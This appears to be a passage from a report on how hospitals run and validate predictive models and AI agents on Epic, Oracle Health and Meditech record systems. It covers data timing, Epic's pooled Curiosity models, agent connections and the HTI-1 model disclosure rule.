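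According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*, the software combines a model's scores with patients' later outcomes and what staff did for them. A dashboard shows the model's performance overall and by age, sex, race or ethnicity. The software works with models from Epic and from others, although the 2024 version could not assess generative AI. Epic's Seth Hain said it automates data collection and mapping, the slowest part of validation. Some people in the industry saw a conflict of interest in a vendor supplying the software to check its own products. Epic's Corey Miller replied that the software does not depend on any of Epic's code.

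Duke Health and the University of Wisconsin's UW Health agreed to study how the software works in practice. Both hospital systems belong to the Health AI Partnership, a group that develops good practice for AI in hospitals. Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* first reported that the whole partnership would use the software, and later corrected this to the two systems.

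The functions that Epic described at the launch cover scores, outcomes, interventions and patient groups, but not when each input became available or who entered it. Hospital staff can tell from scores and outcomes that a model has become less accurate, but not whether the cause is a shortened medication list, a late blood count or a change in the patients. Automatic mapping could even hide a fault, because if the same wrong mapping supplies both a model's inputs and the outcomes used to check it, the two may match even when both are wrong about the patient.

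If the record of interventions includes the time of each order, it could help a hospital account for clinicians' actions. The hospital could discard every score calculated after the first antibiotic, culture or lactate order and recalculate the AUROC, as Kamran and colleagues did. Dutta and colleagues ran the same test with order times from their own data warehouse.

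## Analytics platforms from Oracle Health and Meditech

Epic supplied the record systems of more than 42% of acute care hospitals in 2024, and Oracle Health supplied nearly 23%, according to Healthcare Dive. Oracle entered this business by buying the EHR vendor Cerner for more than $28 billion. Meditech, a long-standing vendor, sells the Expanse record system. Hospitals that use Oracle Health or Meditech depend on their own vendor, outside companies and their own staff for predictive models, because they cannot load a model into Epic's hosting platform or switch on Epic's sepsis score.

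### HealtheDataLab and the children's readmission models

Cerner built HealtheDataLab so that its customers could train models on their own records without running a large computer system. Its development partner was CHOC, a children's hospital in Orange County, California. Ehwerhemuepha, Gasperino and colleagues (2020), in *HealtheDataLab*, describe the route the data took:

1. HealtheIntent, Cerner's platform for managing the health of whole populations, collected data from the record and other sources and combined them into one history per patient.
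2. HealtheDataLab received these data automatically and kept them in encrypted storage on Amazon's cloud. Depending on a project's ethics approval, researchers saw either identifiable records or records without names and with shifted dates.
3. The data came in one of two formats, FHIR or Cerner's own model. Cerner's model followed the form in which HealtheIntent had received the data, so it could differ from source to source.
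4. Researchers wrote their programs in notebooks, and Spark, a free program for processing large datasets, divided the work among many rented computers.

HealtheDataLab stored millions of items in a common FHIR format, so a laboratory result had the same fields whatever its source. If a hospital later ran a model on live data requested through FHIR, the field names would match those in the training data. The values could still differ, because the live data would have passed through a different pipeline.

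Spark helps with calculations that involve every patient. To count each child's hospital visits in the previous six months, it can divide the children among several computers, keeping all of one child's visits on the same computer. Adding computers shortens the calculation but not the wait for new data, which depends on how often HealtheIntent passes on its updates. Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues do not say how often that is, or whether the copy keeps the time at which staff entered each value.

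The team used the platform to predict which children would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They compared their models with LACE, a score that uses length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and emergency visits.

| Patients | Outcome | AUROC | AUROC of LACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOC, earlier model without chemotherapy stays | Unplanned return | 0.79 | not reported |
| CHOC, new model | Unplanned return | 0.823 | 0.695 |
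| CHOC, new model | Any return | 0.876 | 0.679 |
| 48 other hospitals | Any return | 0.845 | 0.701 |

The new models at CHOC were random forests. On the data from the 48 hospitals, a random forest and a neural network did equally well. Those data covered 1.4 million hospital stays between 2000 and 2017 and came from a database of de-identified records that Cerner's customers contribute.

The two models for any return had an easier task because some returns are planned. A child having chemotherapy, for example, often goes home and comes back on a set date, and predicting that return counts as a correct prediction. The 48-hospital database did not separate planned from unplanned returns, and Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the result.

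Much of the accuracy came from a child's past. In the half of the data that the team used for training, 45% of children whose stay was itself a readmission came back again within 30 days, compared with 7% of the others. For a yes-or-no fact like this one, the AUROC is

(1 + share of returning children with the fact − share of other children with it) / 2

The shares were 49.2% and 8.5%, so the AUROC is (1 + 0.492 − 0.085)/2 = 0.70. This single predictor separates the children about as well as the whole LACE score. It is known on the day of admission, and a data warehouse that is a day behind can supply it.

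The models also used inputs that become complete only later, namely the full length of the stay, the drugs given during it and groups of diagnosis codes. The falls team in Wisconsin had to abandon such codes because coders added them days after the visit. The AUROC of 0.845 therefore applies to predictions made after discharge, for example to choose which families a nurse should phone. A model that scored children during their stay would have less information, although the history of earlier visits would probably preserve much of its accuracy.

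The test was also easier than real use because the team divided the stays at random into training and test halves. Both halves covered the same years and hospitals, and a child with several stays could appear in both. The results are therefore weak evidence of performance in later years or at hospitals outside the 48 studied.

### Getting a score back into Cerner's record

Ehwerhemuepha and colleagues conclude that hospitals can develop systems of this kind to build models and deploy them back to the record. They did not run a model live in the record themselves, and they say they did not demonstrate automatic deployment because that function was "still nascent".

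Slides from a February 2020 webinar, eHealth Initiative's *AI and Machine Learning* (2020), show how CHOC used the earlier model in the meantime. Case managers, who plan patients' discharge and follow-up, received its predictions in spreadsheets and worked with high-risk children every day from admission to discharge. The hospital had expected about one in three high-risk children to return within 30 days, but 52% did, along with 26% of the medium-risk group and 5% of the low-risk group.

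CHOC described this as better performance than predicted. The model ranked children well but underestimated the risk for those at greatest risk, even though the extra attention should have reduced their returns. The hospital also reported a statistically significant fall in returns within seven days, but it compared one period with another, so other changes in care could have contributed.

For its refined model, CHOC wanted to replace the spreadsheets with patient lists inside the record. A diagram of the connection shows a data warehouse and a server on the hospital's premises. William Feaster, who was in charge of health information at CHOC, said that returning results to clinicians in the record was "the real challenge".

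In December 2019, Miliard's *Cerner expands AWS relationship with new machine learning initiatives* described a Cerner platform with which data scientists would build, deploy and monitor models on Amazon's cloud. According to Health Data Management's *Cerner aims to expand its reach with use of Amazon Web Services*, Cerner also provided a way to integrate new models into its record, Millennium. But two months after the December announcement, the hospital that had helped Cerner develop HealtheDataLab still described integration as the hard part. The hospital's account is stronger evidence than Cerner's description because it comes from a customer's experience.

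Stony Brook Medicine, on Long Island, had less need for a live connection. Its slides from the same webinar show models that it trained and ran within HealtheDataLab, using health records and insurance claims. One project predicted a long-term measure of blood sugar for patients in a registry. This measure changes over months, so a delay of a few days matters little.

### What Oracle's customers use in 2026

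HealtheIntent is now called Oracle Health Data Intelligence, which Oracle (2024) describes as a platform that works with any vendor's record. Oracle (2024) reported in October that Advocate Health, a large hospital group, uses it for population health. According to Oracle's *Population health*, the company also sells a hosted data warehouse with ready-made reports and machine learning models. These products suit questions about groups of patients, such as who is overdue for a check-up.

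A hospital with data scientists can train its own models on Oracle's general cloud service, described in Oracle's *Data Science Service*. Oracle's *Train Machine Learning Models for Healthcare Use Cases* shows a design that starts with data in cloud storage or an Oracle database, so the hospital has to copy the data there from the record. To run the model live, the hospital also needs current inputs and a way to return the scores, both of which Epic's platform includes. Building these two parts was most of Stanford's work on DEPLOYR.

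Millennium remains in use under the name Oracle Health Foundation EHR. Most of Oracle's recent AI products for this system produce text. Oracle (2026) reports that Southwest General, a hospital in Ohio, uses an agent that drafts notes in 18 outpatient specialties. Pennic (2026) reports in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Expands Note Generation* that a version for emergency departments and wards takes triage notes, earlier documentation, laboratory results and imaging directly from the record.

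The agent for nurses that Oracle launched in September 2026 could matter more to predictive models because it lets nurses chart individual values at the bedside by voice (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*). If a nurse speaks a blood pressure instead of typing it an hour later, every model that uses vital signs receives it sooner. A hospital could test this by comparing the delay between measurement and entry before and after the launch, provided the measurement times are accurate.

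### The rebuilt Oracle record

In August 2025 Oracle launched a new record system built on separate infrastructure. *Oracle Health launches new AI-powered EHR* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a "coexistence strategy", in which clinics can use the new system alongside Millennium and the two share data. Oracle planned to add hospital functions by mid-2026. At the launch, Oracle said that customers would be able to extend its agents, build their own or integrate models from other companies.

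In November 2025, Oracle's new record was available only to outpatient providers, according to Advisory Board (2025). Shore Medical Center, a 196-bed hospital in New Jersey, signed a contract in February 2026 that covers both its wards and its clinics. Oracle's announcement, carried by WebWire as *New Jersey-based Shore Medical Center and Shore Physicians Group Select Oracle*, gives December 2027 as the completion date. Oracle announced a version for cancer care in September 2026 (Kobus-McAllister, 2026, *Oracle Unveils New Oncology EHR With Embedded AI*).

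Some news reports of installations don't make clear which version is being installed. *GDIT Deploys PATH EHR Across Indian Health Service Facilities* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to Native Americans, has begun replacing its old record system with Oracle Health's cloud platform, which could mean either version.

Seema Verma, who runs Oracle Health, said the database behind Oracle's new electronic health record lets AI models work from "live, evergreen data", as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle ramps up agentic AI for healthcare*. On its website, Oracle promises "near real-time insights". Neither phrase specifies how old the data can be, and the near-real-time tables at Michigan could be almost eight hours old.

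A hospital that runs the new system alongside Millennium should find out how long data takes to get from Millennium to the new system before it connects a model. If a laboratory result arrives in Millennium at 10:00 and reaches the new system at 10:05, a model that reads the new system at 10:02 uses the previous result, although a doctor who has Millennium open can already see the latest one. The five-minute delay is hypothetical, and the actual delay may be much shorter, but a research team would need to know the actual delay to reconstruct what the model could have read.

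Oracle formally reviews the AI models in its own products. Developers must supply a data assessment, an evaluation of the model and a plan for monitoring both inputs and performance, according to a summary of the process (Oracle, 2024). Reviewers who did not build the model examine these documents, and users of the health record can read a "model card" with details of each model. The summary does not specify how soon a value must reach a model, or mention keeping the history of individual values. Monitoring inputs might catch a medication list that suddenly becomes shorter, but that would depend on what Oracle's developers chose to measure.

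### Meditech's alerts, trackers and partnerships

Meditech's built-in tool is Surveillance, which the company calls its predictive analytics solution. Hospitals use it for alerts, lists that track patients with particular conditions, and status boards. At Frederick Health, the software finds orders for specialty beds and shows which room each bed is in, so nurses can locate one (MEDITECH, 2024).

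This live query is useful, but it doesn't make predictions. Meditech's description of Surveillance mentions quality measures and rapid interventions but doesn't explain how the software makes a prediction, how long a new result takes to trigger an alert, or how a hospital could add its own model. It also gives no accuracy figures, so a customer would have to ask Meditech for all of this information.

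An alert that follows a written rule avoids some of the problems in the earlier cases. If a hospital wants a warning whenever a patient has a temperature above 38.5°C and a systolic pressure below 90, nobody has to train the rule on a warehouse copy, so there is no mismatch between the training and live data paths. Late charting still affects the rule as much as it affects a trained model.

Meditech's main cloud partner is Google. Meditech began offering Expanse on Google Cloud in 2019, according to HIT Consultant's *MEDITECH to Offer Expanse EHR Through Google Cloud Platform* (2019), and the two companies have worked together on AI since 2021, according to Business Wire's *Fraser Health to Leverage Generative AI for Clinical Documentation*. Moving Expanse to Google Cloud changes where the database runs, but doesn't by itself give a hospital's model any new access to it.

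The AI projects mostly help staff find and write text. Fraser Health, in Canada, worked on drafting clinical documentation. According to a MEDITECH case study, Mile Bluff Medical Center piloted a search tool that also covers old faxes, scanned documents and handwritten notes. These documents could eventually supply inputs for models, but a scan's date shows when someone filed it, and the facts in it may be years older.

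Meditech also brings in other companies' models. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with Lifemed AI, whose neural networks check bills before a hospital sends them to insurers (Pennic, 2026, *MEDITECH Partners with Lifemed AI to Arm Hospitals Against Payer Claims Denials*). These checks can wait until staff have finished the record, so their success would not show that the same connection is fast enough for a model that predicts patient deterioration.

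*MEDITECH Completes Expanse Implementation Across 34 Hospitals* (Pennic, 2026) reports that HCA Healthcare, one of Meditech's largest customers, had 72 of about 182 planned hospitals on Expanse by August 2026. HCA combines data from about 47 million patient visits a year to compare care between hospitals. Until it finishes replacing the older Meditech software, a model that covers the whole group would have to take its inputs from records in both the old and new systems.

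### How many hospitals run a model, and who supplies it

In a 2024 survey of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the United States, 71% reported using predictive AI within their record system, up from 66% in 2023. Use differed sharply between customers of the leading record vendor, almost certainly Epic, and other hospitals.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Leading vendor | Other vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Use a predictive model in the record | 90% | 50% |
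| Of those, have a model from their record vendor | 90% | 59% |
| Of those, have a model from another company | 51% | 54% |
| Of those, have a model they built themselves | 56% | 38% |
| Of those, checked accuracy locally for all or most models | 80% | 52% |

Only the first row covers all hospitals, so multiplying it by each of the other rows gives shares of each vendor's customers. About 81% of the leading vendor's customers use at least one of its models, compared with about 30% for the other vendors. About half of the leading vendor's customers use a model they built themselves, compared with about 19% of the other vendors' customers.

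Part of the gap in model use between vendors reflects the size and wealth of their customers, since Epic sells mainly to large organisations. Hospitals in a larger group were much more likely to use a model than independent ones (86% against 37%), and large hospitals were more likely to use one than small ones (96% against 59%).

The figures also cover more than real-time models. Hospitals could count older statistical scores, and the question was whether a model's output appeared in the record, so a score updated once a day counts the same as one updated every minute. About half of the hospitals responded. A decision by one large chain can also affect the totals by changing many hospitals' answers at once. The share of for-profit hospitals using models they had built fell from 83% to 43% in a single year, which is hard to explain as dozens of hospitals separately abandoning their models.

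### Without Epic and without data scientists

Hillsboro Health, a 25-bed hospital that chose Oracle Health, is typical of hospitals that rely on their vendor for technology. Oracle presents its products as a way for them to make the most of limited staff. A hospital like this is unlikely to hire the engineers that Stanford or Madison needed, but it can still make some useful choices.

The cheapest option is to start with a public score, such as the National Early Warning Score, or a written rule in the vendor's alert software. Staff can check either by hand. For predictions that can wait, such as a list of discharged patients to phone, a daily spreadsheet is enough, as it was at CHOC. Someone still has to produce the predictions, and a neighbouring hospital or university may be able to help.

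Buying a model from another company is the main alternative for a warning that needs fresh data. *A Real-Time Early Warning System for Monitoring Inpatient Mortality Risk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a prospective study by a team that included staff of HBI Solutions, a Californian company, and Berkshire Medical Center in Massachusetts. A company can receive HL7 messages or make FHIR requests whichever vendor supplies the record, but the hospital's IT staff still have to approve the connection and check that the company has interpreted each input correctly.

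Before signing, the hospital should ask the supplier a few things in writing:

- Does the model read the live database or a copy, and how often does the copy refresh?
- How often does the model run, and what does it assume when a value is missing?
- Does the software save the inputs to each score, with the time at which it read them?
- Who checks the connection after an update to the record?

An analyst can also measure the pipeline delay without statistics. In a test copy of the record, the analyst enters an abnormal blood pressure for an invented patient and times how long the score takes to change. Repeating this at different times of day would show how much the delay varies. The test copy may run on a different schedule from the live system, so comparing a few real patients' scores with their charts is also worthwhile.

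Checking whether the warnings help is harder in a small hospital. Staff can review the last 40 unplanned transfers to intensive care and count how many had an alert before a doctor first acted on the problem, which avoids crediting the model for repeating a doctor's suspicion. If 20 of the 40 had such an alert, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Staff would also need to count alerts for patients who never got worse. A 25-bed hospital may need years to collect 40 transfers, so it would do better to ask the supplier for results from similar hospitals on the same record system and pool its own cases with theirs.

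## Models trained on pooled records and AI agents that read the record directly

Every model described so far needed people to choose its inputs and connect each one to the live record. Because of that work, Michigan's COVID-19 team limited its model to nine variables, and the Madison falls team limited its model to 15. Epic now offers two ways to avoid this work. Its Curiosity models take in a patient's whole coded history, and its AI agents look up information in the chart when somebody asks.

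### Continuing a patient's timeline

Cosmos is a pool of de-identified records from health systems that use Epic. In August 2025 it covered more than 300 million patients and 310 health systems. Epic merges a patient's records from different systems into one history. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first models that Epic, Microsoft and Yale researchers trained on the pool. The researchers called the models Comet, and Epic later renamed them Curiosity. The training and test data covered 118 million adults and 115 billion events, such as diagnoses, drug orders, laboratory results and visits.

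The team's software writes each history as a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed list of 7,105. A laboratory result takes two tokens, one for the test and one for the decile in which the value falls. A drug order takes up to three. Other tokens represent the time between events, from a few minutes to six months. The model trains by repeatedly predicting the next token in real histories, much as a language model predicts the next word, without being told which outcomes matter.

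To make a prediction, the software gives the model a patient's history up to the present. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats the process until the simulated timeline covers the period of interest. It then goes back to the real history and simulates another timeline.

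Suppose the software simulates 80 timelines for a patient leaving hospital, and 16 of them include another hospital stay within 30 days. The estimated risk of readmission is 16/80, or 20%. The software can also estimate the chance of an emergency visit or a new diagnosis of heart failure from the same timelines, so nobody has to build a separate model or choose features for each question.

The estimate includes random error from the simulation. For a risk *p* and *n* timelines, the standard error is

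√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

When the risk is 20% and the model generates 80 timelines, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so two runs on the same patient could easily give 16% and 24%. Rare outcomes are harder to estimate. With 60 timelines, the smallest nonzero risk the method can report is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, but in some of the tests fewer than 1.5% of patients developed the disease. Generating more timelines helps, but the computation required rises in proportion.

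### Results against models built for one task

Waxler and colleagues tested three sizes of Curiosity model on 78 tasks, using patients excluded from training. For comparison, they trained regressions, decision trees and neural networks separately for each task, on up to five million patient histories. The table compares the largest Curiosity model, which has a billion parameters, with the best of the task-specific models.

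| Group of tasks | Largest Curiosity model against the best single-task model, by AUROC |
|---|---|
| Complications of type 2 diabetes | Better on most tasks |
| Complications of high blood pressure | As good or better on 6 of 10 |
| Flare-ups of a chronic disease | Better on 4 of 5 |
| First diagnosis of a disease within two years | Better on 1 of 6 |
| Heart disease and strokes in patients treated for high cholesterol | Worse on every task |

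The Curiosity model did better on first diagnoses of all six diseases when the team measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when an outcome is rare. Waxler and colleagues suspect that running too few simulations lowered its AUROC on these tasks. They have no explanation for the cholesterol results.

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, November 2026) describes a larger version with 4.3 billion parameters. Its data cover 191 million patients, including 49 million children, and contain 321 billion tokens. The model predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.772 for the older model and 0.719 for a model trained only for that task. Its errors in predicting cholesterol and long-term blood sugar after a change of treatment were 18% to 46% smaller than the older model's. It predicted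 death within 30 days with AUROCs from 0.82 for hospice patients to 0.94 for hospital patients.

These results make a good case for using a general model where a hospital would otherwise have none. They don't show that it would beat a hospital's own model, because the single-task models had to use the same pooled data. A local model can use notes, oxygen levels or ward locations, which are missing from the pooled sequences. The only vital signs and measurements in the 2026 version are blood pressure, height, weight and body mass index, and the software keeps only the latest reading of each in a six-hour window. Without heart rate or breathing rate, the model is poorly suited to spotting patients who are deteriorating on a ward.

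### When events appear in the pooled record

A general model still needs software that converts each patient's live record into the same tokens used in training. Epic can build this software once for all hospitals and tasks, which takes much less work than mapping columns by hand, but a fault in it would also affect every task. If an update caused the software to miss a common drug, the readmission, stroke and kidney disease predictions could all be wrong at the same time.

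The pool can also reproduce infrastructure shift, the loss of accuracy that Michigan measured when its live data differed from its training data. Waxler and colleagues timestamped each laboratory result with the time staff collected the sample. If a nurse draws blood at 06:00 and the potassium result arrives at 07:10, a history cut off at 06:30 would contain a value that a live model could not yet have read. Waxler and colleagues warned users of this format to consider carefully what was known at the moment of prediction.

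Nagarathnam and colleagues removed this leak. Their software now adds a marker without a value when a sample is collected, then adds the value when the result arrives. At 06:30 the model's input shows that someone has drawn blood for a potassium test, which a doctor could also know, but it doesn't include the result. If the collection time is missing or falls after the result, the software puts the marker one second before the result.

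Diagnoses can still appear too early in the training sequence because Cosmos records only the day of a diagnosis. The software places each diagnosis at the start of the visit or at midnight on the day of documentation, whichever is later. If a man reaches the emergency department with chest pain at 10:00, a blood test suggests a heart attack at 11:30, and the doctor enters the diagnosis at noon, the training sequence puts the diagnosis right after his arrival, before the blood test.

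A live model running at 11:00 would have his arrival and the blood draw as input, but no diagnosis. In the training data, the diagnoses for a one-day visit always come before its other events. The model may therefore treat the missing diagnosis as a sign that the visit will not produce one, and underestimate his risk of a heart attack just when a prediction would help. The COVID-19 model at Michigan had a similar weakness, because it treated a late chart entry as evidence that nobody had checked the patient.

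The Curiosity teams avoided much of this problem by choosing when to predict. For example, Nagarathnam and colleagues cut off the histories of hospice and hospital patients at admission, before any of the stay's diagnoses. They also stopped giving the model the main diagnosis when it predicts length of stay, which the older model had received even though a doctor may not know it at admission.

Predictions at discharge are less protected against using codes that were added later. The history at that point includes the stay's diagnoses, and the stay's procedures come from billing codes that the software dates to when the procedure began. A coder may add either kind of code days later. If the pooled record dates such a code to the stay, the readmission test uses information that the live record would lack when the patient leaves, and the AUROC of 0.799 could be too high. The comparison with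 the single-task model would be less affected, since both models had the same advantage.

The tests can't resolve this question because the team drew the test data from the same pool as the training data and split it by patient rather than by date, so both sets cover the same years. Nagarathnam and colleagues call for prospective studies and list several gaps to close before routine clinical use.

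A hospital could check for the mismatch by repeating Michigan's comparison. It would run the model silently, save each live history's tokens, and a month later convert the same patients' charts to tokens again, up to the same cut-off times. Any difference in accuracy between the two sets would come from late entries, corrections or faults in the live conversion. The hospital would have to run this test on its own system because, according to UC Davis Health, researchers can export only aggregate results that Epic has reviewed by hand from Cosmos, not individual records.

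### What hospitals can use by late 2026

Curiosity is not yet part of routine care. Researchers at health systems that contribute to Cosmos have had access to the model since February 2026, and Epic's *About Cosmos* notes that nobody can buy access to Cosmos. Epic reported at its users' meeting in August that 20 organisations were validating the model. It plans to build Curiosity into the record in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic has promised a separate evaluation for each use before the model enters daily work.

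In an early test, Yale researchers used Curiosity to predict what would happen to 3,000 patients after an emergency department sent them home with abdominal pain. It predicted hospital admission after a return visit better than a conventional model did. The task suits the method because the prediction is made at a clear moment and the simulated timeline also shows when the patient might return.

Doctors already use simpler tools that draw on Cosmos. Best Care Choices, which shows how similar patients responded to different treatments, is live at nearly 60 organisations. The "look-alike" feature finds patients similar to one with an unusual case. Doctors used it 25,000 times in a year, or about 70 times a day across all the health systems that have it.

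Computing time will limit how often Curiosity can run. For each readmission estimate, Nagarathnam and colleagues generated 80 timelines of up to 1,500 tokens each, or up to 120,000 tokens per patient. That is manageable once per discharge, but repeating it for a full hospital every 15 minutes, as often as Epic updates its Deterioration Index, would take about a hundred times as much computing for each day a patient stays.

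### Agents that look things up

An AI agent is a language model that can use other software. When a doctor asks what has changed since a patient's last visit, the agent decides which notes, results and orders to request, reads them and writes an answer. Some agents can also take actions, such as booking an appointment. An agent can use a sentence in a nurse's note about a fall at home without anyone first creating a data column for that information.

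Epic has three agents of its own. Art helps clinicians with documentation, Emmie helps patients with scheduling and questions, and Penny handles billing (MedCity News, 2026). More than 300 health systems use Art's chart summaries, which also cover records from other hospitals. In an Epic survey, 68% of users said summaries with these outside notes included information they would not otherwise have found.

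Agent Factory, which Epic previewed in March 2026, lets a hospital adapt Epic's existing agents or build its own without writing code. ECU Health built an agent that summarises patient transfer requests, and Epic estimates that it saves 20 hours a week. Early adopters have the software now, and Epic plans a wide release in 2027.

Epic argues that it is well placed to build such agents itself. McGunigal, its cognitive computing developer, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Epic is building AI agents into its EHR* that a strong agent requires a good understanding of the data model, the workflow and the actions it will take. The argument is reasonable for tasks inside Epic but weaker for tasks that also need another company's software, where agents need connections to outside applications.

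Many of these connections will use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to reach outside data and tools. Outgoing connections let agents in Epic use other companies' applications, and incoming ones let outside agents use functions in Epic. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Connectors, launched on October 21, will give Epic's agents and those from Agent Factory access to outside applications. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Epic intends to support both directions on the same timetable.

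| Connection | What it allows | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Factory | Hospitals build or adapt agents that work in Epic | Early adopters; wide release in 2027 |
| Connectors and outgoing MCP | Agents in Epic read from and act in other applications | Developers can distribute ready-made connectors from March 2027 |
| Incoming MCP | Outside agents use functions in Epic | Planned for 2027, with no month or list of functions |
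| ChatGPT's Epic plugin | Clinicians ask ChatGPT about their patients' charts | Launched in September 2026; read-only |

### What an agent reads and what it leaves behind

ChatGPT's Epic plugin is a clear example of what an outside agent can do today. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, the plugin requests data through FHIR after each clinician signs in with their own Epic account. It can retrieve notes, medications, conditions, visits and laboratory results, but only for patients whose charts that clinician may open. It cannot place orders, message patients or change the record. The hospital's Epic team decides which kinds of data to approve.

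The plugin requests data when it needs them, so there is no nightly copy to wait for, but charting delays remain. In the earlier example, where a nurse charted a blood pressure of 84 late, an agent asked at 09:00 would report the previous evening's 118 and might confidently describe the patient as stable. A long conversation can add another delay, because the agent may retrieve laboratory results at 09:00 and reuse them at noon. OpenAI advises clinicians to check the source record and the relevant dates.

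An agent is not trained on data from the hospital's warehouse, so it avoids the mismatch between training queries and live queries, but it has no fixed list of inputs. It may read ten notes for one patient and three for another, or search for "fall" and miss a note that says "found on floor". A hospital can check whether a predictive model with 15 features received all of them, but it is harder to check whether an agent missed a note it should have opened.

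In OpenAI's evaluation of the answers, physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 uses, including medication reviews and handover summaries, and rated 99.1% of the responses safe (*Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). That is a strong result for summaries that a clinician will review. But a safe response can still leave out a result that arrived late, and a hospital can't calculate an AUROC from summaries because they don't give probabilities.

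Reconstructing an answer later requires a record of the data behind it. ChatGPT links its answers to the supporting parts of the chart, and the healthcare version has audit logs. But a link may not preserve the value the agent read. If a nurse later corrects a value from 84 to 88, a doctor who follows the link may find 88 and not know where the agent got 84. Stanford's DEPLOYR avoids this problem by saving the inputs with every prediction.

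*Epic UGM 2026*, from the consultancy Healthcare IT Leaders, advises hospitals to set up an audit trail before they launch an agent, logging the agent's actions, the data behind each one and the time of any human approval or correction. For the reason above, the trail should store the values themselves and the time of each request. It should also include searches that found nothing. Epic describes Agent Factory as a platform for building and monitoring agents, so a hospital should ask whether the monitoring keeps this information and for how long.

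Connectors to other software add to what the audit trail must record. An agent in Epic might take a glucose reading from a device company's application and use it in a summary. Epic's record would then need to include both the time of the reading and the time the agent retrieved it. An agent could also use a connector to request a risk score from a hospital's own model, and the record would then need to include how old the model's inputs were.

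Some agents could instead improve the data that models read. Nurses at 11 health systems now use Art to help with charting at the bedside. If this gets vital signs into the record sooner, every model that reads them would benefit, as with Oracle's agent for nurses.

### The argument over outside access

Deans reports that Antonia Papajani, who manages Epic's relations with outside companies, announced the incoming connections at a public discussion in Las Vegas in November 2026. The other participants included Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development; Brendan Keeler, who leads work on data exchange at the consultancy HTD Health; and Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer who advises a health software company.

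Keeler doubted that the new protocol, MCP, would by itself let outside agents do more. "MCP is just an API," he said, meaning that it can offer only the functions that the record system already makes available to other software. Agents that use Epic's screens as a person does can sometimes complete more of a task, which gives developers a reason to build them. Howard replied that direct connections are generally faster and cheaper to run than software that clicks through screens, though he accepted that such software has its uses.

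They could both be right, because a direct connection is better only where one exists. For predictive models, the functions a connection offers matter more than its protocol. An outside model needs to read recent vital signs, retrieve the time staff entered them and write its score where a nurse will see it. A list of the incoming functions would show which of these Epic intends to allow.

STAT had reported complaints that outside developers and hospital customers struggled to get access or help from Epic. Howard said, "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application," and argued that patients and health systems choose which applications connect to their data. Papajani said that developers can use Epic's open.epic site without the company's approval, and that anonymous complaints are hard to address without details.

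ChatGPT's plugin has some support for Epic. A hospital's Epic team requests it, OpenAI approves the request, and the hospital enables it. But even if a hospital can connect any agent it likes, it may find that none can do the job, because Epic decides which functions exist.

Keeler acknowledged that Epic had changed its support programme for developers, but said that some still worried about the agreement's wording on intellectual property. Particle Health, which moves medical records between organisations, lost access to Epic's data for a time and is suing Epic over its platform for insurers, alleging that Epic abuses a monopoly. Holt, who interviewed Particle for The Health Care Blog, reports that the company is serving customers again while the case continues.

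The question of who pays will matter more as use grows. Epic's *Conference Summary* from 2025 counts more than 800 public interfaces for developers and over 110 proprietary ones. Howard's point about cheaper connections concerns the cost of running software, not what Epic may charge for access. Agents could add a lot of traffic. If 500 clinicians each asked 20 questions a day and an agent made 15 requests per question, Epic's servers would receive 150,000 requests a day, about five times as many as from a model that scores a 30-bed ward every 15 minutes with ten requests per patient. Someone has to pay for the extra computing, and a charge per request would favour agents that read less of the chart.

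### Hospitals that wait

Epic said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers used its AI, and by August it offered about 120 ready-made AI features, but customers don't necessarily use all of them. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding off on 50 Epic AI features and plans to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight (Diaz, 2026, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*).

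That pace is sensible, because checking 50 features at two weeks each would take an analyst about two years. The results that hospitals and Epic have published for agents mostly concern workload. Ochsner Health saved more than 1,000 hours of call-centre work in ten months with Emmie's question-answering feature, and Community Health Network had 73% fewer billing messages. Such results can justify using an agent to answer billing questions. An agent that summarises a deteriorating patient's chart needs a different check, in which a nurse or doctor compares its answers with what was in the record at the time.

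## United States rules on disclosing where a model and its data come from

A hospital that buys a sepsis score can ask who trained the model, on which patients and for what use. It can also ask who entered each value the model reads, such as a blood pressure, when they entered it, and whether anyone changed it later. In the United States, separate rules cover the model and its data. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required record vendors to disclose facts about their models, but that requirement ends on December 28, 2026. The standards for exchanging health records cover part of each value's history, and they remain in force.

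### What vendors have had to disclose about a model

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for EHR software. Vendors take part voluntarily, but hospitals need certified software for Medicare's interoperability programmes. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

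The HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) required vendors to give users a set of facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool in their certified software. People in the industry call this set of facts a model card. According to Healthcare Dive, the requirement took effect at the beginning of 2025.

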